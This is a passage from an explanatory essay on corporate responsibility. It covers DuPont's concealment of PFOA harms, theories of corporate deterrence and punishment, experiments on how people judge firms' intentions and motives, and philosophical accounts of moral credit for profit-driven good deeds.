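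The calculation shows what a company interested only in profit would have done at various odds, but not what odds the executives had in mind or whether they made such a calculation at all. Campos (2018), in *Uncovering Through Discovery*, accepts the analysis and stresses that it was possible only because courts can force companies to disclose documents. He worries that reforms meant to make disclosure cheaper will encourage companies to make incriminating information harder to find.

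### Why litigation, regulation and reputation all failed

People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. DuPont had its lawyer teach employees what not to write down about PFOA, and in 1994 executives who received a memo about its effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. When victims do find out, a company can offer them more money to stay silent, and they and their lawyers gain little by warning anyone else. Lawyers who are paid only if they win also tend to avoid long, uncertain cases. The lawyer Rob Bilott could fight DuPont for almost twenty years because his firm paid him a salary.

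Regulators depended on DuPont for information too. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA could not order tests of PFOA without evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice only the companies had such evidence. DuPont used several names for the chemical in its reports, which made the reports harder for officials to connect. When the company found more PFOA in water than its own limit of 1 part per billion, it worked on changing the limit, and a team it had appointed jointly with the state regulator later raised the limit to 150. A state official who had signed an agreement with DuPont then joined the consultancy DuPont was paying to carry it out. The EPA's penalty of $16.5 million equaled at most about two months of the profits that DuPont had expected PFOA to protect in 1984.

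A company's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the harm, spreads the news and convinces people that it is true. Customers, workers or investors then have to care enough to leave. Local newspapers relied on DuPont's advertising, and some of the Tennants' neighbours shunned them for suing the area's biggest employer. National newspapers took little interest until the lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. Someone who buys a frying pan in California loses nothing when the manufacturer's supplier pollutes a river in West Virginia.

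The delay also protected the people in charge. By 2003, when the national press began to cover the scandal seriously, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no news coverage linking the business executives behind the 1984 decision to it. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for much of the 2000s, later became chairman of Bank of America and of Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability. In 2015 DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours, and began referring journalists' questions to it.

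### Making delay expensive

Shapira and Zingales doubt that raising the penalty would be enough, because a larger penalty gives a firm more reason to hide the evidence, which makes punishment less likely and slower to come. They would rather make secrets harder to keep. Employees who report pollution could receive a share of the penalty, as people who expose fraud against the American government already do. Courts could order firms to pay for independent research and hold directors liable for failing to monitor serious risks. A tax on confidential settlements would make silence more expensive. For chemicals that never break down, they would also require companies to prove safety in advance, though they admit that Europe's stricter approach has not yet solved the problem.

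Another of their proposals changes the deterrence condition directly by having courts add compound interest at the firm's own rate r for all t years of delay. The penalty then grows to L(1 + r)^t, so the delay no longer helps the firm. In the first example, the firm would owe about $10 billion after 30 years, and an even chance of paying this would have an expected present value of $500 million. Most American courts that award such interest use simple interest, which at 8 percent for 30 years would raise the penalty to only $3.4 billion, with an expected present value of about $170 million.

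Few firms could pay $10 billion, however. Even correctly calculated interest won't deter a firm that expects to have no money left when the penalty is due.

### No body to kick

*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) takes its title from a remark attributed to Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor. Thurlow thought it foolish to look for a conscience in a corporation, since it has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked".

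Coffee describes a "deterrence trap". Suppose a corporation worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8 percent chance of conviction. A fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to outweigh the gain, but the corporation can't pay more than $10 million. A fine of $50 million would therefore deter it no more than a fine of $10 million. A selfish person may not be able to pay a large fine either, but can still fear prison.

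Limited liability makes the trap worse because it puts the owners' other property out of reach. For example, a company worth $200 million might be able to earn an extra $150 million from a process with an even chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If its owners had to pay for all the damage, their expected bill would be $500 million, and they would refuse. As shareholders, they can lose only what is in the company. If they leave the $150 million there, they have an even chance of gaining $150 million or losing $200 million, which is still a bad bet. But if the company pays it out as dividends before anyone discovers the damage, they keep it either way. Their expected loss is then only $100 million, so the process is profitable for them, and the victims may have to bear $800 million of the damage.

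A corporation can also dissolve, or move a dangerous business into a separate company with less money, whereas a burglar can't transfer responsibility for his burglaries to someone poorer. This doesn't always work. The judge in the DuPont litigation warned that creating Chemours would not necessarily protect DuPont from its legal liabilities. But victims may have to spend years establishing who owes them money.

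*Corporate Incapacitation* (2019) supports W. Robert Thomas's argument that courts can incapacitate a criminal corporation even though they can't jail it. For example, a court might forbid a company to handle certain chemicals, much as it might take away a dangerous driver's licence. Such a ban can work regardless of the company's wealth, but innocent employees could lose their jobs.

In one respect, corporations are easier to penalize than people, because they can last much longer. DuPont still existed 33 years after the 1984 meeting and could pay its victims, whereas most of its directors from that time had long since stopped working.

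### Who pays the fine

Coffee distinguishes four groups who may bear the cost of a corporation's fine. Shareholders lose some of their shares' value, and lenders hold riskier debt. If the fine threatens the company's survival, workers may lose their jobs. Where competition is weak, the company may raise its prices, so the customers the law was meant to protect end up paying for the offence.

The case for shareholders as the fairest of these targets is that they may have profited from the crime. That case is weaker after a long delay because, unlike a burglar who goes to prison for his own crime, the shareholders who bear the penalty may not be the ones who profited. Someone who bought DuPont shares in 2016 helped pay for the 2017 settlement, while people who had sold theirs in the 1990s kept their share of the earlier profits.

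Judges know that innocent people will bear part of the penalty, and Coffee thinks this is one reason they have imposed such small fines. In an American price-fixing case over electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate offender paid $16,550. Very large penalties, on the other hand, can frighten innocent companies into settling. A company with only a 10 percent chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit would still save money on average by settling for $2.5 million. After prosecutors charged the makers of cardboard boxes with price-fixing in 1978, most of the companies settled the private lawsuits that followed, for a total of about $310 million. Two of the largest went to trial on the criminal charges and won.

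Coffee's solution is to make corporations pay severe fines in new shares instead of cash. A company with 10 million shares might have to give 2.5 million new ones to a fund for victims of crime, which would then own a fifth of it. The company would keep the money it needs for wages and equipment, so the fine would be less likely to hurt its workers. The fine could also be much larger, because most companies are worth far more than the cash they can raise. Managers who own shares or stock options would lose money, and they might fear that someone would buy the fund's shares as a first step towards a takeover. The cost would still fall on shareholders who had nothing to do with the crime, including recent buyers.

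Hasnas (2022) would abolish corporate criminal liability, which the US Supreme Court authorised in 1909 when it held a railway company criminally liable for its employees' actions. After abolition, victims could still sue for compensation. Whether a corporation can deserve blame is a separate question from whether fining it prevents harm.

### Punishing the managers

If punishing the company harms the wrong people, prosecutors could punish the managers who made the decision. Managers can go to prison, and they often gain less from a corporate crime than the company does, so they should be easier to deter. But Coffee points out that the company may also punish a manager for obeying the law.

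Suppose a manager can win an important contract only by paying a bribe. If he refuses, he has a 75 percent chance of losing his job. If he pays, he has a 25 percent chance of a criminal conviction, which he considers three times as bad as losing his job. The two expected punishments are equal, so a slightly more demanding boss would make bribery the better choice for him. Coffee concludes that prosecutors need to pursue both individuals and companies. If the law punished only individuals, senior executives could go on setting impossible targets and replace any manager who went to prison. If it punished only the company, the manager might take risks that were bad for the company but good for his own career.

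In practice, American prosecutors have often punished neither companies nor their executives very severely. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Coffee contrasts the early 2000s, when executives of Enron and WorldCom went to prison, with the period after the 2008 financial crisis, when prosecutors increasingly signed deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets conditions for a set period. Coffee blames the mistaken belief that leniency would make companies cooperate, and a lack of money and staff for long prosecutions. In getAbstract's interview *The Prosecutor’s Role Has Been Minimized*, he adds that large banks spread decisions across so many people that it is hard to say who made them. Prosecutors also fear that convicting a large company could destroy it.

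Such settlements don't reliably prevent further offences. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often similar companies offend for the first time. A bank with 200,000 employees has many potential offenders, and two offences twenty years apart may be unrelated. But if a settlement costs less than the offence earned, a company that seeks only profit has no reason to change.

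### Are firms easier to deter than people?

Some economists argue that firms should respond to penalties better than people do. Many people commit crimes when they are angry, drunk or desperate, and give little thought to the sentence. A large company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate the cost of breaking the law before it acts. Coffee attributes a related argument to the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who generally trust markets. A company already monitors its staff and can dismiss an employee on suspicion, while the state has to prove guilt in court. On this argument, if the penalty on the company is high enough, it will police its own employees better than the state could.

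This is convincing for offences that are easy to detect and whose cost the company can afford. When detection is unlikely or penalties come late, careful calculation makes a firm more dangerous. Someone with a vague fear of getting caught might have installed the incinerator, but a company that calculated the present value of a penalty in 2017 would not have. Many people would also be ashamed to poison their neighbours, whatever the odds of punishment. Coffee notes that the stigma of a conviction is a severe penalty for an executive but matters less to a corporation.

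Firms also calculate less well than the argument requires. Coffee cites experiments in which business people took greater risks in small groups than alone, and companies make most of their decisions in small groups. Overworked managers often accept the first solution that seems good enough, which may be to falsify a report. Information also gets lost on its way up, and a penalty can't influence a chief executive who doesn't know about the risk the company is running. Bilott questioned DuPont's chief executive under oath and concluded that the executive had apparently not known how dangerous PFOA was.

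Records make companies easier to punish, but a company that understands this will keep fewer. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have recently begun to treat missing records about a company's most serious risks as evidence against its directors. This gives directors a reason to ask questions and write down the answers, although a state law passed in 2025 limits shareholders' access to company documents. Some of the most damaging records in the DuPont case came from the lawyer who had taught employees what not to write down. In emails he thought were private, he complained that the company would rather "save some money" than do the right thing.

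## Whether firms intend the good they do

A firm normally intends the most obvious good it does, which is that its product works. Some other benefits are unintended, and many writers describe the good that firms do in general this way. Smith's merchant raises the nation's income without meaning to, and Wagner-Tsukamoto classes the benefits of competition as unintended. Harm can be unintended too. Nothing suggests that the DuPont executives who met in 1984 wanted anyone to fall ill. Illness among the plant's neighbours earned the company nothing and was only a consequence of making Teflon cheaply.

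### Ends, means and side effects

An end is what an agent ultimately wants from a plan, and a means is something the agent brings about to reach that end. Agents intend both. A side effect is a result that the agent foresees but seeks neither as an end nor as a means. A woman who drives to work intends to start the car and get to work, but she only foresees that her tyres will wear down. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to imagine that the result didn't occur and ask whether the agent would still reach the end. The woman would still get to work if her tyres didn't wear down, but not if the car didn't start.

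Philosophers dispute whether a company can have plans of its own, so "the firm's intention" here means what the people who run it plan on its behalf. The vaccine maker's end is profit. To make a profit it has to sell doses, and to sell them it needs approval, which requires showing that the vaccine protects people. If the vaccine protected nobody, the plan would fail. The firm therefore intends to protect patients, as a means to profit. Its managers may also foresee that schools will reopen and that hospitals will have more room for people with other illnesses. These benefits are side effects of the plan, because the firm would earn just as much from its doses if neither happened.

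Which benefits a firm intends as a means to profit depends on what the buyer pays for. If a government paid a bonus for every week that schools stayed open, the firm would intend to keep them open. When buyers can't check what they are getting, a firm can profit without intending the benefit they want. Beech-Nut needed its customers only to believe that they were buying apple juice. The washing-machine company needs its machines to last only until the guarantee runs out. If a vial of salt water could pass the trials, a vaccine maker that cared only about profit would have no reason to intend anything better. Such a firm intends to benefit its customers only as far as somebody can check the benefit and will pay for it.

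Competition also brings customers a benefit that firms would prevent if they could. In the earlier example of the cheaper production method, each firm intended to undercut its rivals slightly, but none wanted the price to fall as far as it did. The fall in price fits the usual description of unintended good much better than the product does, because a baker can't ignore whether the bread is edible the way a merchant can easily ignore the nation's income.

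A firm can intend a benefit for selfish reasons. Two companies might both plan to protect the same patients, one for the money and the other for the patients' sake, in which case they would have largely the same intentions but different motives. Most research on how people judge firms concerns either intentions or motives, and the results are easier to interpret if we distinguish the two.

### The chairman who cares only about profit

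Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. In 2001 Alfred Mele held that no one can, while Michael Bratman thought people sometimes can. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan public park about the question.

Each person read one of two versions of a story, chosen at random. In the first, which roughly half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care about helping it.

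Of those who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Yet the chairman has the same goal in both stories and is equally indifferent to the side effect.

Knobe then tested a military scenario on 42 people, in case the result had something to do with corporations. A lieutenant who wants only to capture a hill sends soldiers to the top, knowing that this will move them into enemy fire or, in the other version, out of it. In the harmful version, 77 percent said he had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30 percent said he had intentionally taken them out of it in the helpful version. Across both experiments, people rated the blame deserved for harm at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise deserved for help at 1.4. Mele changed his mind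 after reading a draft of the paper. Knobe didn't treat ordinary usage as decisive, since side effects might be unintentional even if people call them intentional.

Researchers have repeated the chairman experiment many times, mostly with people who were easy to recruit. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of 2,295 people from private households in Germany. In this sample, 90.5 percent said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment and 7.5 percent said he had intentionally helped it, an even larger difference than in New York.

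The German data also show how far judgements about intention can explain blame and praise. On a scale from 1 to 6, blame averaged 5.18 and praise averaged 2.44.

| Did the chairman act intentionally? | Average blame for harm | Average praise for help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.34 | 3.90 | 1.44 |
| No | 3.70 | 2.32 | 1.38 |

Even among people who gave the same answer about intention, people were much readier to blame than to praise, with a gap about half the size of the original. Different judgments about intention therefore don't fully explain why people blame more than they praise, though a point of praise may not be exactly equivalent to a point of blame.

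The effect was almost 11 percentage points stronger among people in managerial jobs than among others. Managers were more likely to say that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and less likely to say that he had helped it intentionally. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that managers may find it easier to see the situation from the chairman's point of view. If so, taking his point of view doesn't make people more lenient about his intentions. The effect was about 20 points weaker among first-generation immigrants. These comparisons were exploratory and covered many characteristics, so some differences may be due to chance.

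### Why people answer this way

According to some explanations, moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Knobe originally suggested that people call the harm intentional because they blame the chairman for it, and he has since argued that people use the concept in a partly moral way. On this account, someone who calls the harm intentional and the help unintentional is not necessarily mistaken.

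Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer think that the chairman's callousness makes people want to blame him, and that this distorts their view of what he intended. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman instead explain people's answers by what they convey in conversation. "He didn't do it intentionally" usually serves as an excuse, so people who think the chairman has no excuse avoid saying it, whatever they believe about his plan.

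Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. People see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts for the profit, and they think that we incur costs intentionally. They don't see the help as a cost, so they don't think he helps intentionally. Someone who has to pay an extra dollar for a large drink pays it intentionally, even if they care only about the drink. If the drink comes in a special cup they don't want, it is much less natural to say they got the cup intentionally.

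In *Norms and the Knobe Effect* (2010), Richard Holton bases his explanation on a difference between breaking a rule and following one. You break a rule intentionally if you know you are breaking it and go ahead, but you follow one intentionally only if you let it guide you. A driver who stays under the speed limit only because the traffic is slow isn't intentionally obeying it, but one who knowingly exceeds it to reach a meeting is intentionally breaking it. The chairman knows that he shouldn't harm the environment, but that rule plays no part in his decision when he happens to help it.

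Machery's and Holton's accounts both make the common answers reasonable, but they have different implications for firms. Suppose a polluting process saves a company money and nobody disapproves of the pollution. Machery's account still allows people to call the pollution intentional if they see it as a cost, while Holton's gives them no reason to, because the company breaks no rule. The chairman experiment can't distinguish between the accounts, because the harm in it is a cost and causing it also breaks a rule.

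Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that the effect almost certainly has no single explanation, because some people don't show it and its strength varies between groups. That conclusion is too strong, because a single mechanism could produce the same variation if, for example, some people cared more about the environment than others.

None of this applies directly to the vaccine maker's main achievement, which is protecting patients. The help in Knobe's story is a side effect, whereas the firm has to protect patients to get paid. The experiments suggest that most people would deny that the company intentionally reopened the schools, but they are no reason to deny that it intentionally protected patients.

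### A board in the chairman's place

In Knobe's story, a single man decides for the company. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced him with a board that gives the same reply. They asked 65 people to rate, from 0 to 8, how strongly they agreed that the board had acted intentionally, and counted 5 or more as agreement. About 97 percent agreed that the board had intentionally harmed the environment, and 21 percent agreed that it had intentionally helped the environment. Among another 75 people, the average rating was 7.2 for blame and 3.5 for praise.

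People might have been thinking of the individual directors, who say "we don't care" in this version. Michael and Szigeti therefore removed the quotation and told 102 new participants that every board member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed and the board approved it.

| Who makes the decision | Participants | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was intentional |
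|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman, New York | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, New York | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, Germany | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Board that speaks as "we" | 65 | 97% | 21% |
| Board whose members all opposed the plan | 102 | 76% | 23% |

Most people still found an intention to harm in the last case, though they should have found little if they were only adding up the directors' intentions. Michael and Szigeti conclude that ordinary people are "collectivists", who attribute intentions and responsibility to groups beyond those of their members. They don't claim that this makes collectivism true, but they think philosophers who reject it have to explain why so many people are wrong.

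The last experiment leaves some room for doubt, because a director can personally oppose a plan and still vote for it out of duty to the shareholders, as Friedman might have advised. Participants who imagined such votes could have attributed the harm to the directors. In a further experiment, Michael and Szigeti mentioned no people, only a company called ACME Inc., but participants may still have pictured whoever ran it. Other researchers have repeated two of the experiments and found the same asymmetry, but they think opinions about groups are too divided to show that most people are collectivists.

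People's answers may also depend more on wording than on any theory of groups. Masaharu Mizumoto (2018) asked people, without giving them a story, how natural it was to combine words such as "intentionally" with various verbs. The asymmetry between harming and helping still appeared, though its strength varied by language. "Intentionally helped" may sound odd because we normally assume that people who help mean to. If so, the experiments with boards are weaker evidence of how people understand companies than they seem. Whether a group can really have intentions is a separate philosophical question.

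### Does profit look harmful?

The chairman announces his motive, but most firms don't, so people have to judge their motives from what they know about the business. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) argues that Americans tend to see profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society.

Their first two studies concerned real firms and industries. Econlib, an economics website, described an early version in 2010. Participants rated 40 of the largest American companies on their profits and their value to society. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.62, so perceived profit statistically accounted for nearly 40 percent of the differences in perceived value. For whole industries, the correlation was −0.67. Participants were good at guessing which firms made the most money, so perceived value also had a strong negative correlation with actual profit,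 at −0.57.

These correlations don't show that the public is wrong. As Nordhaus's estimates suggested, high profits often have little to do with innovation. A higher price on any given sale also leaves the firm with more and the customer with less. People who distrust very profitable companies may have noticed this.

The third study is harder to explain in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked participants to read about invented organisations, and varied only whether each was described as "for-profit" or "non-profit". In the early version, one organisation collected donated blood plasma and sold it to hospitals, and another sold fair-trade coffee. Participants expected an organisation to do more harm when it was labelled for-profit. In the fourth study, participants treated doing more harm to society as a way for a company to increase its long-run profits.

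Participants in the last three studies became less hostile to profit when the researchers prompted them to think about a firm's long-run incentives, such as its need to keep its customers. Prompting them to think about the short run made no difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people readily see how firms can profit from doing harm but overlook how they can profit from doing good.

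A few questions about the future may not change anyone's mind for long, and the first two studies don't show what caused the ratings. FORRT's *Anti-profit beliefs*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt, from 2021, to repeat part of the work. Its results were mixed.

### Good deeds that pay

People also judge individuals harshly for profiting from doing good. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) describes an experiment about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace only because he wants her to go out with him. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter, others at a coffee shop. He did a good job in both cases, but helping the homeless apparently lowered people's opinion of him. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated his morality at 4.75 if he helped the homeless and 5.62 if he served coffee.

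In another experiment, a business owner called Mulberry wants to attract customers to his shops, and either gives millions to charity for the publicity or spends the same amount on advertising. The donation is a means to his end, so its benefit is not accidental, but people still rated him slightly lower for giving than for advertising. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 501 Americans and found a larger difference. Mulberry scored 5.28 for the donation and 6.76 for the advertising, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the advertising would rate him higher about 72 percent of the time.

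The result reversed when participants learned how else Mulberry could have used the money. Some in the charity group read that he could have spent it on advertising, and some in the advertising group read that he could have given it to charity. These participants gave him 6.56 for the donation and 5.58 for the advertising. Newman and Cain think that a donation makes people compare Mulberry with someone who gives unselfishly, while people who read only about the advertising don't wonder why he didn't give the money away.

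The effect can also cost charities money. In another experiment, participants had to hire a fundraiser for either a charity or a corporation. One candidate always raised $1 million and charged $10,000. The other, a for-profit firm, charged 5 percent of what it raised but could raise more. On average, participants passed up about $173,000 for the charity to avoid the for-profit firm, but only about $59,000 for the corporation. Newman and Cain cite the real case of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years but collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. One annual event that had brought in $71 million then raised only $11 million.

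Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, explains the effect by the praise that good deeds usually earn. We reserve praise and trust for people who give something up to help others, and someone who does good for gain seems to be claiming that reward without making the sacrifice. In a new version of the volunteering story, with 798 participants, the man told the woman at the start that he was there only because he wanted to date her. He scored 5.07 at the shelter and 5.09 at the coffee shop, compared with 4.63 and 5.33 in the original version. Alcala and colleagues had already found that people considered Mulberry more deceptive when he donated than when he advertised.

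If deception is the problem, a drug company that openly sells its products for profit should attract less of this criticism than one that calls its pricing a gift to humanity. Even so, the volunteer got no extra credit for helping the homeless when he admitted his motive, though the help no longer counted against him.

### What investors will pay for a good motive

Landier, Sastry and Thesmar (2026), in *Corporate Intent*, tested whether a firm's motive affects what people will pay for its shares. They recruited 1,399 Americans online and first checked that the participants understood how to value a share. A share that pays a guaranteed $2 dividend right away and nothing afterwards is worth $2 to someone who cares only about money.

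Over 18 rounds, participants stated the most they would pay for a share in a company. They knew the dividend and whether the company polluted more or less than the industry standard, and they usually read a short statement from its chief executive. In some rounds, the chief executive of a cleaner company said that it had chosen its production technique to make the most profit. In others, he said that it put the environment first, or that it pursued both aims without ranking them.

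Participants paid about 7 cents more per share, roughly 3 percent of its cash value, when the company expressed concern for the environment, even though the dividend and the pollution were held fixed. They paid less when it said it cared only about profit. They valued companies that claimed both motives about as much as those that claimed only environmental concern. A company that was cleaner overall but ran a dirty division lost nearly all the extra value people placed on its cleanliness.

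The statements changed what participants believed about a company and its chief executive. When the chief executive of a cleaner company claimed to care about the environment, 68 percent thought that reducing pollution was the company's main goal, compared with 12 percent when he gave priority to profit. With no statement, participants put the chance that he gave to environmental causes at 40 percent. That estimate rose by 32 percentage points if he claimed a good motive and fell by 13 if he admitted to a selfish one. Participants also thought that executives with selfish motives were more likely to commit fraud and sell unsafe products.

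None of this could affect a single guaranteed dividend, so Landier and colleagues conclude that people simply dislike owning shares in companies whose managers have certain motives. Their finding also weakens the claim that seeking profit and serving society are equivalent when both lead to the same action. If shareholders, customers or workers accept a sacrifice for a company's policy because they believe its motives are good, they may stop once the company explains that the policy is good for profits.

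An earlier paper by three of the same economists and a colleague, *The Moral Preferences of Investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2022), reports an experiment in which people paid more for shares in firms that benefited others and less for shares in firms that harmed them. Equal benefits and harms changed the price by equal amounts, so people don't always give harm more weight than help. They may do so mainly when they are judging what someone intended or deserves, as in Knobe's experiment.

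### Are these judgements mistakes?

The first reason to call these judgements mistakes is that an act can do the same good whatever the motive. A vaccine protects a patient equally well whatever its maker wanted, and a hospital can spend Mulberry's money whatever his reasons for giving it. People seem to notice the problem when they can compare cases. Participants who read both volunteering stories rated the two men's morality about equally, at 5.11 and 5.33, and recognised that the one at the shelter did more good. A judgement that one reminder can reverse also looks more like an effect of what people happened to think about than a settled moral view. According to The Psychologist, Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry that hostility to profit leads voters to support policies that leave society worse off.

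The opposing argument is that knowing an agent's motive helps us predict what it would do in other circumstances. Suppose that a clean process earns a firm 10 and a dirty one earns 9. A firm that cares only about profit will choose the clean process, and so will one that is willing to give up 3 in profit to avoid polluting. If the dirty process later earns 12, only the first firm will switch. People downstream therefore have good reason to ask about the firm's motives while the river is still clean. Hafenbrädl similarly argues that individuals who help for unselfish reasons are more likely to help again when they gain nothing from it, so it makes sense to prefer them as partners.

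This defence works well for judgements of character and trust. It also suggests why participants in *Corporate Intent* cared about motives even when the dividend was certain. In real life, a manager's motives affect what shareholders and neighbours can expect next year, so people have a useful habit of considering them, and they may keep doing so even when an experimenter excludes the future from the scenario.

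What an agent would do in other circumstances explains the chairman experiment less well, because in both stories the chairman would help or harm the environment depending on which was profitable. If people were judging only by that, they should give the same answer about both stories. They need some further reason to call only the harm intentional, such as Machery's point about costs or Holton's about rules. The chairman's willingness to harm the environment for profit does help explain why he gets so little praise for helping it.

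It also doesn't explain why Mulberry should score lower for a donation than for an advertisement, since he apparently does whatever brings in customers in both cases. The suspicion of deceit explains this better, and that suspicion may often be unfair. Mulberry never said he gave the money out of kindness. The mistake is clearest in the hiring experiment. Participants knew exactly how much each fundraiser would bring in, and the choice concerned a single event, so the for-profit firm's motives couldn't reduce what the charity received. Participants who rejected the firm left the charity with less money.

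The label "for-profit" is some evidence, though weak, of how an organisation may behave when nobody can check its work, which is why non-profit hospitals can seem reassuring. People who conclude from the label that a company harms society are making a claim about its results, not just predicting how it would act in other circumstances. They could check that claim by looking at the company's products, prices and pollution.

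The public's general suspicion of companies is equally hard to assess. Barcellos and Emett surveyed 1,225 American adults for *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism* (2025) and found that respondents thought about half of all public companies misreported their finances or committed other misconduct every year. That is far above the documented rate, which leaves out misconduct that companies have hidden. The large number of reports submitted during the EPA's 1991 amnesty suggests that companies can hide a lot.

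Even if people are right to care about motives, they can be too easily persuaded that a company's motives are good. Barcellos and Emett also found that people became less cynical after reading that a company had commitments beyond profit. A company that seeks only profit can publish such a statement at almost no cost, and has good reason to if the statement raises its share price by 3 percent. A company's conduct when decency costs money is better evidence of its motives, as when Merck decided to give away its river-blindness drug or DuPont decided not to build an incinerator.

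## Whether good done for profit deserves moral credit

Moral credit is the appreciation, trust or gratitude that an agent deserves for doing right from a good motive. If customers knew that a company had done the right thing only for profit, they would be just as well off, but they might wonder whether they owed it any gratitude. Immanuel Kant would have denied moral credit to a firm that seeks only profit, and so would the later philosophers who revised his view. Real companies are harder to judge, because their members act for many different reasons and it is unclear what a company's own motive would be.

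### Kant's shopkeeper

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Shopkeepers have a duty not to overcharge inexperienced customers. But where there is plenty of trade, a fixed price is also good for business, so the shopkeeper's honesty gives us no reason to think that he acts on principle. Kant does not suppose that he treats his customers equally out of love for them either, and concludes that he acts "merely with a selfish view".

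For Kant, an act's moral worth depends on the agent's maxim, the principle on which he acts, and not on the act's results, which other causes could also have produced. The shopkeeper's maxim leads to fair prices only while they are profitable. Similarly, someone who fears losing his good name may decide never to make a false promise, because the consequences of a lie are hard to foresee. But Kant notes that breaking this rule of prudence "may often be very advantageous to me", as Hobbes's Foole also noticed, whereas breaking a rule of duty is always wrong.

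Kant denies true moral worth to selfish acts, and also to the help a kind man gives because he enjoys making others happy, though he thinks such help deserves "praise and encouragement". The vaccine maker that checks each batch to protect its sales therefore fails Kant's test, but so would a company whose scientists love curing people. A company could pass only if it made the checks because duty required them.

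### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, agrees with Kant about the shopkeeper but not about the kind man. She first separates whether an act is right from how much praise the agent deserves for it. If two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on an accountant's advice, their gifts are equally good but they don't deserve equal praise. Kant never denied that the shopkeeper did the right thing, and John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by their consequences, still held that motives make a great difference to how we judge the person. We can therefore judge a firm's conduct by its results and its claim to credit by its motives, without having to choose between an outcome ethics and a motive ethics, as Wagner-Tsukamoto supposed we must.

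On Arpaly's view, people deserve praise for doing right if they act for the reasons that make the act right, even if they don't think of it as their duty. Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery amounts to stealing, but he deserves credit for it because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. Wanting to do right isn't enough to earn praise. Arpaly imagines an extremist who thinks it wrong to kill Jews but not other people, and who spares a woman only because she is Jewish. He deserves no praise, because his reason for sparing her is unrelated to why killing her would be wrong.

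The shopkeeper's good conduct is an accident in the same sense. Arpaly argues that this would remain true even if an invisible hand made profit-seeking reliably lead to right action. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a great novel. If she is right, better incentives could make firms' good conduct completely dependable without earning them any moral credit.

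The vaccine maker fails Arpaly's test, although it pays close attention to whether a batch could hurt patients, which is what makes the checks right. It also intends to protect patients, but only as a means to profit. Arpaly understands moral concern as an intrinsic desire, which means wanting something for its own sake. The firm lacks this concern because it cares about injured patients only because they sue and stop buying.

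Moral concern also comes in degrees. Arpaly describes one person who helps others even through a severe depression, another who helps only when nothing is troubling her, and a third who gives to charity on a whim because her credit card is close to the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most praise because it would take more to stop her from helping. Companies could differ in the same way. The company described earlier would give up to 3 in profit to avoid polluting. It deserves some credit for keeping its clean process, which earns 10, when the dirty one would earn 12. But it would switch if the dirty one earned 14, so it deserves less credit than a company that would still keep the clean process.

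### The greeting-card company

These tests assume that a company has a motive as well as intentions. *Corporate Moral Motivation* (MacDonald, 2019) illustrates the difference with an example. If I throw a canoe paddle to a drowning man, my intention is to save him, but my motive may be that he is my friend or that he owes me money.

MacDonald then imagines a greeting-card company that switches to recycled paper with everyone's support. The chief executive wants to leave a legacy. A senior director expects the change to build long-term value, and the head of regulatory affairs wants to get ahead of future rules. The communications chief looks forward to the press release, and the head of human resources expects better morale. One ordinary employee thinks the change is morally right. Another believes that God gave people the Earth to protect.

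All seven answers are honest, so better information wouldn't tell us which one was the company's motive. MacDonald concludes that in such cases there may be no fact about what the motive was. We could look for a "line of best fit" through the members' reasons, but no single reason has majority support here. The company's mission statement may not help, because managers often ignore such documents. Executives' egos explain Enron's accounting fraud much better than its stated aim of maximising shareholder value does. MacDonald also rejects the assumption that every company's motive is profit. Economists find it useful for predicting how companies behave on the whole, but it can be wrong about any one of them.

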